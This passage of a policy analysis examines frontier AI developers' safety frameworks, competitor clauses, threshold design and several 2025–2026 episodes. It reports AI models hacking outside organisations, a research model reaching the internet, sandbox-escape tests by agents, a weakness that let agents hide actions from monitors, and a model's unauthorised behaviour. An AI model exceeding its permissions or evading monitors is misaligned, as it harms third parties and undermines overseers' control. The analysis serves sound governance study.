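A developer also needs facts that its rivals may keep secret. It has to establish that a rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards won't raise the total risk. If it has an 80 percent chance of being right about each, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right about all three is about 51 percent. A company eager to release a model will also tend to make errors that favour the release.

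Other industries don't let companies reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation also compares systems, but with the opposite effect, because a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A company that recognised a risk, adopted a safeguard and then dropped it because of a rival may also face legal trouble, since it would struggle to claim that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

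GovAI's researchers recommend against accepting these comparisons as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They leave detailed remedies to later work by companies, industry bodies and policymakers. A reasonable first step would be for an outside evaluator with access to both models to confirm the facts, so that neither company has to rely on guesses about the other.

### How small increases add up

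Even accurate comparisons can lead to a large increase in risk. Suppose each new release may carry up to 10 percent more risk than developers accepted in the last one. After ten releases, the accepted risk can be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start. Six companies that each release four models a year will make ten releases in five months. After a year, the accepted risk can be almost ten times the original level.

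These figures pessimistically assume that every release uses its whole allowance. With steps of 5 percent, ten releases would raise the accepted risk by a factor of 1.6. But each company could honestly describe its own step as small, and nobody is responsible for adding up the steps. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep". Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow.

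The risk keeps growing because the baseline moves. If developers compared every release with the same fixed starting point, the limit would stay at 1.1 times the original risk no matter how many models came out. This is a good reason to tie baselines to a year, as OpenAI does for biology by using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival also helps, because two companies that both kept this promise couldn't take turns undercutting each other. A third company that hadn't made the promise could still lead both to lower their protections to just above its own.

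### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy tied each level of model ability to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before that level's protections were ready. As late as May 2025, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

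Anthropic had loosened some of the requirements before it dropped the pledge. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the list of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It said it had made the change because few employees could steal a model and the threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but when a company relaxes a standard just before having to meet it, rivals cannot know whether the company could have met the original.

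The largest change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable | No general promise; delays only under stated conditions |
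| Protecting model weights from theft by states | A company commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Planned safety levels | Escalating tiers, two levels ahead of current models | Safeguards for the next capability level only |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | None; only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration, remains |
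| Argument that risks are acceptable at that first threshold | Anthropic would write one | A recommendation for the whole industry, at the higher threshold |

Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, which would include some models that only its staff can use. It promised a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" as well, with goals that it describes as public but not hard commitments. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

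Anthropic's main stated reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards.

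People still dispute whether the original promise was ever unconditional. The competitor clause, in a footnote, would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if others didn't match them. A commenter on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier essay on such commitments, which described delaying development "if needed", and thinks it would be odd if this silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and did not correct it. The footnote shows that the pledge was conditional, but a rival deciding how far to trust Anthropic would reasonably have relied on the headline commitment.

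Anthropic used to begin with strict future safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopted this approach, each could wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards first.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They suggest promises that Anthropic could make alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.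 They also thought that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it blamed a collective action problem. Amodei's November proposal for a federal law partly addresses that criticism.

The risk reports give rivals more information than they had before. But a report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies a release does nothing to stop that release. A pause would have been a large enough sacrifice to show that Anthropic really considered the danger unacceptable.

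Anthropic has also revised its remaining threshold for automated research twice since version 3.0, in April and July 2026. Under the July revision, AI tools that make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been do not cross the threshold if other obstacles keep the overall pace steady. The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR later judged to have plausibly crossed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic timed the change to avoid a result, and its declaration in November that it had met the threshold counts against that suspicion. Rivals would not have to guess at a company's motives for changing a threshold if the company also reported how its current models would fare under the old wording.

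### OpenAI's rewrites

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the number of risk levels in its framework from four to two and added its competitor clause. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique posted online, concedes that the abandoned levels, Low and Medium, required little of the company, but objects that they had helped people think about how dangerous a model was before it reached High. They could also have given rivals an early warning.

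*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the revision. AI Lab Watch found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. However, it objected that OpenAI hadn't stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which makes the framework less of a commitment.

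OpenAI announced another rewrite on 18 August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (the next section covers the incident). According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. It said its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. The measures included closer monitoring throughout development and earlier use of alignment and security safeguards.

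OpenAI kept using the old framework. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that the company was still using that label on 5 November. The separate governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote "remains the foundation" of its approach.

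OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework and changed its practices, including the safety cases it introduced by November, but it is not known to have published the new version by early December 2026. Its recent practice appears to be stricter than the published framework. That is better than the reverse, but rivals still can't rely on it, because a company can drop an internal practice without amending any document.

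There is also some doubt about who applies the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### Vague words, self-graded tests and missing reports

Discretion lets a developer avoid a threshold without using a clause or changing the text. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of the early frameworks and cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, from OpenAI's first framework, as an example. The British government had already suggested a better standard in 2023, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold.

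Meta's framework gave the company even more discretion. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) quotes its definition of critical risk, which applied only if Meta could not mitigate the danger "in the proposed deployment context". Whether a model was classified as critical could therefore depend on Meta's confidence in its own filters. If the company expected a filter to work and it failed, it would have released a model that it had never classified as critical. A clearer framework would require the developer to establish first what the model can do, and then to assess separately whether the safeguards are adequate.

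Developers also choose most of the tests and grade the results. At Google DeepMind, an internal safety council reviewed how the company applied its framework. Anthropic sets the goals in its roadmap, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It must have a risk report reviewed externally only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the automated research threshold, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Anthropic defends this by saying that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them.

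OpenAI has since taken a step in this direction. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announces a pilot with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. They are assigned to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it is unclear whether they will also check OpenAI's decisions about which thresholds a model has crossed.

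Bank stress tests show one way to divide the work of testing between companies and regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the scenarios for testing their own resilience. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve sets standard scenarios, and banks may use their own models to calculate the effects. AI developers could likewise run tests that a regulator or standards body had designed. An outsider would still need to check that the developers had tried hard enough to bring out their AI models' abilities.

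If a developer publishes no report, outsiders may be unable to see any of these choices. In early 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It had earlier committed to publishing such information. Ayobami notes that by some benchmarks it outperformed other leading models, including ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had warned were close to helping people build biological weapons. Google may have carried out every test it had promised, but outsiders could not know this when the model came out. A rival deciding whether to delay its own release for more testing would have had to trust that Google had done the tests or assume that it had not.

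### What an exact line costs

An exact number makes a breach easier to prove, but it also gives the company a target to stay just below.

Suppose a model succeeds at 60 percent of hacking tasks. Its developer removes training material that resembles the tasks on the official test, and the score falls to 48 percent, below the threshold the developer promised not to exceed. On other hacking tasks the model still succeeds 58 percent of the time. The developer has kept its promise and released a model that is almost as dangerous as before. An evaluator could catch this by keeping some tasks secret and comparing the model's score on them with its score on the official test.

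Developers are most tempted to lower a score when a single point makes a large difference. If a score of 50 means a 60-day delay and a score of 49 means none, one point is worth two months of sales. A gradual rule could instead require two days of delay for every point above 20. A score of 50 would still bring a 60-day delay, but lowering it by one point would save only two days. But developers would have to agree on a whole schedule of delays instead of one number.

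Exact promises are also expensive to make. If a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a badly placed threshold will force it into a needless pause costing $2 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $600 million. A vague promise costs much less, because the company can decide what it means when the time comes. A company asked for an exact number will therefore probably choose a high one or refuse. Making an exact promise also exposes the company to more criticism if it later changes its mind. Some people lost trust in Anthropic after it dropped its pledge, a risk not faced by companies that had never promised to pause.

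Anthropic also argued in 2024 for abandoning tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or trigger safeguards for models that were not dangerous. Both are good reasons to let someone update the tests, but not necessarily to leave that decision to the developer.

Ayobami proposes ways to combine an exact threshold with judgement. One is to list example tasks for each level of risk and count any unlisted task of similar difficulty. Training a model to fail the listed tasks would then be pointless, though a regulator would have to judge what counts as similar. Another is to give regulators discretion over developers just below the threshold. In Ayobami's example, every developer training with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to follow the rules, and regulators could apply them case by case between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. American bank regulators have a similar power over banks with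 $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

Capability thresholds could work the same way, with discretion only to add safeguards, not to waive them. If a model scored 50 percent, the safeguards would apply automatically, and the developer could not argue that the result didn't count. If it scored between 35 and 50 percent, an outside evaluator could still require them, for example because the model did much better on the secret tasks. A developer whose model scored 49 percent therefore couldn't be sure of being allowed to release it without safeguards.

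## What developers did when thresholds were crossed

If precise thresholds help rivals coordinate, then when a developer names a threshold, judges that a model has crossed it and changes course, rivals with similar models should do the same. In five episodes between May 2025 and December 2026, developers sometimes took those three steps, but rivals seldom followed.

### Biological safeguards in 2025

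Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the protections its policy required once a model passed the lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had passed this threshold, though it hadn't confirmed that it had. It added classifiers that blocked a narrow range of requests about such weapons, and it protected the model weights with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the servers, which gives staff time to notice a theft because the weights are a very large file. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte.

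Eight weeks later, on 17 July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology, also without definitive proof that it had reached that level. OpenAI had warned in June that it expected its next models to reach High. It used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a second model to check those conversations for answers to block.

Both companies had specified their thresholds beforehand, and both acted when they suspected a model had crossed one, without waiting for confirmation. They changed the protections around the model but not its release, and neither announced a delay. They could do this because they had anticipated the threshold and prepared for it.

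Other developers did less, or acted later. Google DeepMind reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level set below the company's threshold, but in November it judged that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed the threshold. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, then published one in August that described filters for biological and chemical weapons. Meta released its Llama 4 models with downloadable weights in April and is not known to have declared any threshold crossed.

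Anthropic and OpenAI acted alike, but OpenAI probably wasn't following Anthropic's lead. The wording of OpenAI's High threshold dates from April 2025, a month before Anthropic acted, and companies don't usually build such a monitoring system in eight weeks. More likely, the two companies had similarly capable models and became worried about the same thing at about the same time.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

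In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyberattack capability and released it with safeguards. In the first published results from AISI's simulated company network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 1, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. Anterola and colleagues describe this as evaluation "without a policy commitment to trigger safeguards".

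Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so.

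So the company without a threshold restricted its model more than the company with one. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that limiting such a model to vetted customers would lead to less than 1 percent of the added harm expected from public access with misuse filters. The exact figure is unreliable, but vetted access is clearly the tighter restriction.

A rival could not have predicted any of this from Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could have released the model to everyone in March without breaking a promise, and its policy did not specify what would end the hold or whether the next model would be handled the same way. Anthropic's good judgement protected the public about as well as a threshold would have in this case, but it gave OpenAI no commitment to rely on.

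Anterola and colleagues also warn that if one company adopts weaker trigger conditions, others will face pressure to match it. In April, however, OpenAI kept and applied its High threshold, although its closest competitor had no equivalent.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra as Critical is the clearest example of a developer applying a threshold to its own disadvantage. The Preparedness Framework had included a Critical level for cyberattacks since its first version in December 2023. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach that level, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified the model as Critical. A model at this level needs safeguards while it is still being developed, and the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

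The hold was short. Two days after the designation, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers but reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. This is consistent with the framework, which allows development and release to continue once the safeguards are adequate, although OpenAI alone decided that they were adequate.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change was due to the threshold, because OpenAI tightened its controls in August, the month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in would have given the company good reason to do so even without a "Critical" threshold.

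Anterola and colleagues had found no threshold at Anthropic or Google DeepMind that corresponded to OpenAI's Critical threshold. If either company had trained an equally capable model that week, OpenAI's designation would not have obliged that company to do anything.

### Pauses after incidents

The Hugging Face disclosure was the first of several. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the others. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Staff had discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. On 5 August, it emerged that Meta's Muse had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. On 18 September, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

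OpenAI stopped work several times over the summer and autumn, for different reasons:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What prompted it | Was a named threshold involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Not as the main reason |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's approach to Critical | Yes, in part |
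| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model that reached the internet | No |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | No |

The September pause is the best documented. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Its developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had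 not released a new version.

OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had found and resumed training 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said that agents could not trivially have exploited any route to the internet while hiding from its monitors. It is not known to have published a test it had to pass before restarting. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

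The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI acted on concerns about the model before releasing it. However, the High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, and OpenAI had no published limit on how often a model may exceed its permissions. Developers might find it easier to agree on a limit of that kind than on a threshold for biological uplift, since they could count unauthorised actions per thousand tasks. By December OpenAI had published a system card for a successor, GPT-6.2, but outsiders had no such limit to compare it with.

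Rivals acted alike to some extent. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But no rival is known to have stopped training in September because OpenAI had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, although OpenAI had not yet made it public. OpenAI wrote in November that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply.

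Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores as a reason to stop, because the model has already shown what it can do. But by then the harm has happened, and rivals may learn of it very late. Google's break-ins took place in May and became public in September, which is a long delay if rivals need to notice a breach quickly to respond to it.

### A delay at Anthropic and faster releases at Google

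On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei writes that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision, which Anthropic made "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

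*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, says that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, says that the company is moving technical staff to safety and security work and has paused the general release of new advanced models.

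All of this rests on Anthropic's word. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. But the same post notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". This is better evidence than a chief executive's essay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, even if its exact length is uncertain.

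Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus about two weeks before it declared, on 10 November, that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, so the declaration can't have triggered the delay. Anthropic may have expected to make the declaration, but Amodei's passage doesn't mention the threshold and describes the decision as one the company made on its own initiative.

A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei writes, US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent that day, though some funds had to buy the stock because an index provider was adding it to its indexes at the close. The delay may also hurt Anthropic later, since it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and a late start to pretraining affects next year's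 products.

Google DeepMind was speeding up its development in the same weeks. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that this was because AI systems were helping to build their successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He called this recursive self-improvement, but used the term loosely, because he also said people would keep overseeing the process. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, quotes him as saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

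According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. The releases were 12 days apart on average, but the models are variants of a single generation, so the dates are poor evidence of how quickly Google trains new base models. An interview with Google DeepMind's chief, Kavukcuoglu, is more informative. The company's 2025 framework has a threshold for AI that is "substantially accelerating" AI development, and he described something close to that. Google DeepMind is not known to have declared the threshold crossed, and because the threshold's wording includes no number, nobody outside the company can show that it should have.

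Amodei's announcement came after all four launches, so Google wasn't taking advantage of it. The two companies had chosen to move at different speeds while facing the same public worries and much the same competition.

Put side by side, the cases look like this:

| Case | Named a threshold beforehand? | Judged it crossed? | Changed course? | Did rivals act alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes | As a precaution | Safeguards, but no announced delay | Anthropic and OpenAI did; others only partly |
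| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Released with safeguards | Anthropic went further, without a threshold |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | Not applicable | Held back from February to June | No; OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more widely |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Yes | Yes | A training run on hold, and limited access | No rival had an equivalent threshold |
| OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Not applicable | An 11-day pause and a shelved release | No known matching pause |
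| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Yes, for automated research | Yes, but after the delay was public | At least six weeks | No; Google was speeding up |

No threshold required the longest delays. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. OpenAI began selling the models that crossed its thresholds soon afterward, with added safeguards. That may be how a good threshold should work, since a company that prepares its safeguards in time doesn't need to stop. But developers have hardly tested whether a threshold alone can hold back a finished product for months.

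### How well companies keep their promises

Two studies cover more companies than these cases do, though neither looks at what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration, using a detailed rubric that awarded points for public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

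A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero under this method, so the low figure partly reflects missing disclosure. The difference between weak and undisclosed security matters less for coordination, because rivals can't see undisclosed security any better than the researchers can.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company could reach 52 percent by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Almost none of the frameworks gave a figure for the risk the company would tolerate or specified the capability at which it would pause development.

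These grades measure the text of the frameworks, which can be a poor guide to what companies do. Anthropic would have earned no credit for a cyber threshold in April 2026, even though it was holding back the strongest hacking model at the time. A company could also score well and then interpret every vague word in its own favour. The criteria are based on aviation and nuclear standards, which may be too demanding for a field without decades of accident records, but that doesn't explain why one company scored 8 percent and another 35.

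### Why companies sometimes moved together

Even when two developers acted alike, a threshold may not have been the reason. They might have seen the same evidence, faced the same public pressure, expected the same laws or wanted to hire the same people.

Shared evidence explains the biological safeguards developers added in 2025 at least as well as any threshold does. The leading models were improving at a similar rate, and several developers used the same virology tests. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that two companies would both add safeguards on the evidence alone, and an 80 percent chance that both would if each also paid attention to the other's threshold. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the thresholds mattered should raise it to only 57 percent after seeing both companies add safeguards.

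Public pressure explains the disclosures of 2026 better than capability thresholds do. The companies did not need a threshold to tell that the incidents were newsworthy. Google disclosed its break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* inquired. Anthropic's review of its evaluation runs became public nine days after OpenAI's admission, when every developer could expect to be asked whether its own models had done the same.

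Companies also had reason to act before lawmakers did. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as demonstrating the principles he wants in a federal law. A company that expects a rule may follow it early to influence its wording, or because changing its practices later would cost more. Expected regulation can't be the whole explanation, however, because Google faced the same prospect and was releasing models faster.

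Competition for staff has the most direct support. It comes from Amodei, an interested party, who describes how recruits get other companies interested in Anthropic's practices. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates might praise a practice mainly to show that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Employees can also press their own company, as the researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra did.

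OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is the clearest case of one company following another. By December, both had begun working with outside groups. In thezvi's judgement, neither gives these groups the full employee-like access it had promised, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. The case shows that visible practices can spread between rivals, but both companies kept their own thresholds.

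Thresholds may have had some influence even if these explanations are right. OpenAI would probably have protected Astra less thoroughly if its framework had never mentioned a Critical level, because somebody inside the company would have had to persuade colleagues without an existing policy to cite. It is harder to find an effect on OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI said it doesn't know their standards, which is evidence against such an effect, although it said so while arguing for shared standards.

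If several developers adopted the same threshold on the same exam, researchers could run a cleaner test by comparing models that scored just above it with models that scored just below. With a threshold of 50, for example, the press, lawmakers and job applicants would hardly distinguish a score of 49 from a score of 51, and the evidence of danger would be almost the same. If safeguards increased sharply at 50 in every company, the threshold would be the likely cause, unless developers were holding their scores down to stay below it.
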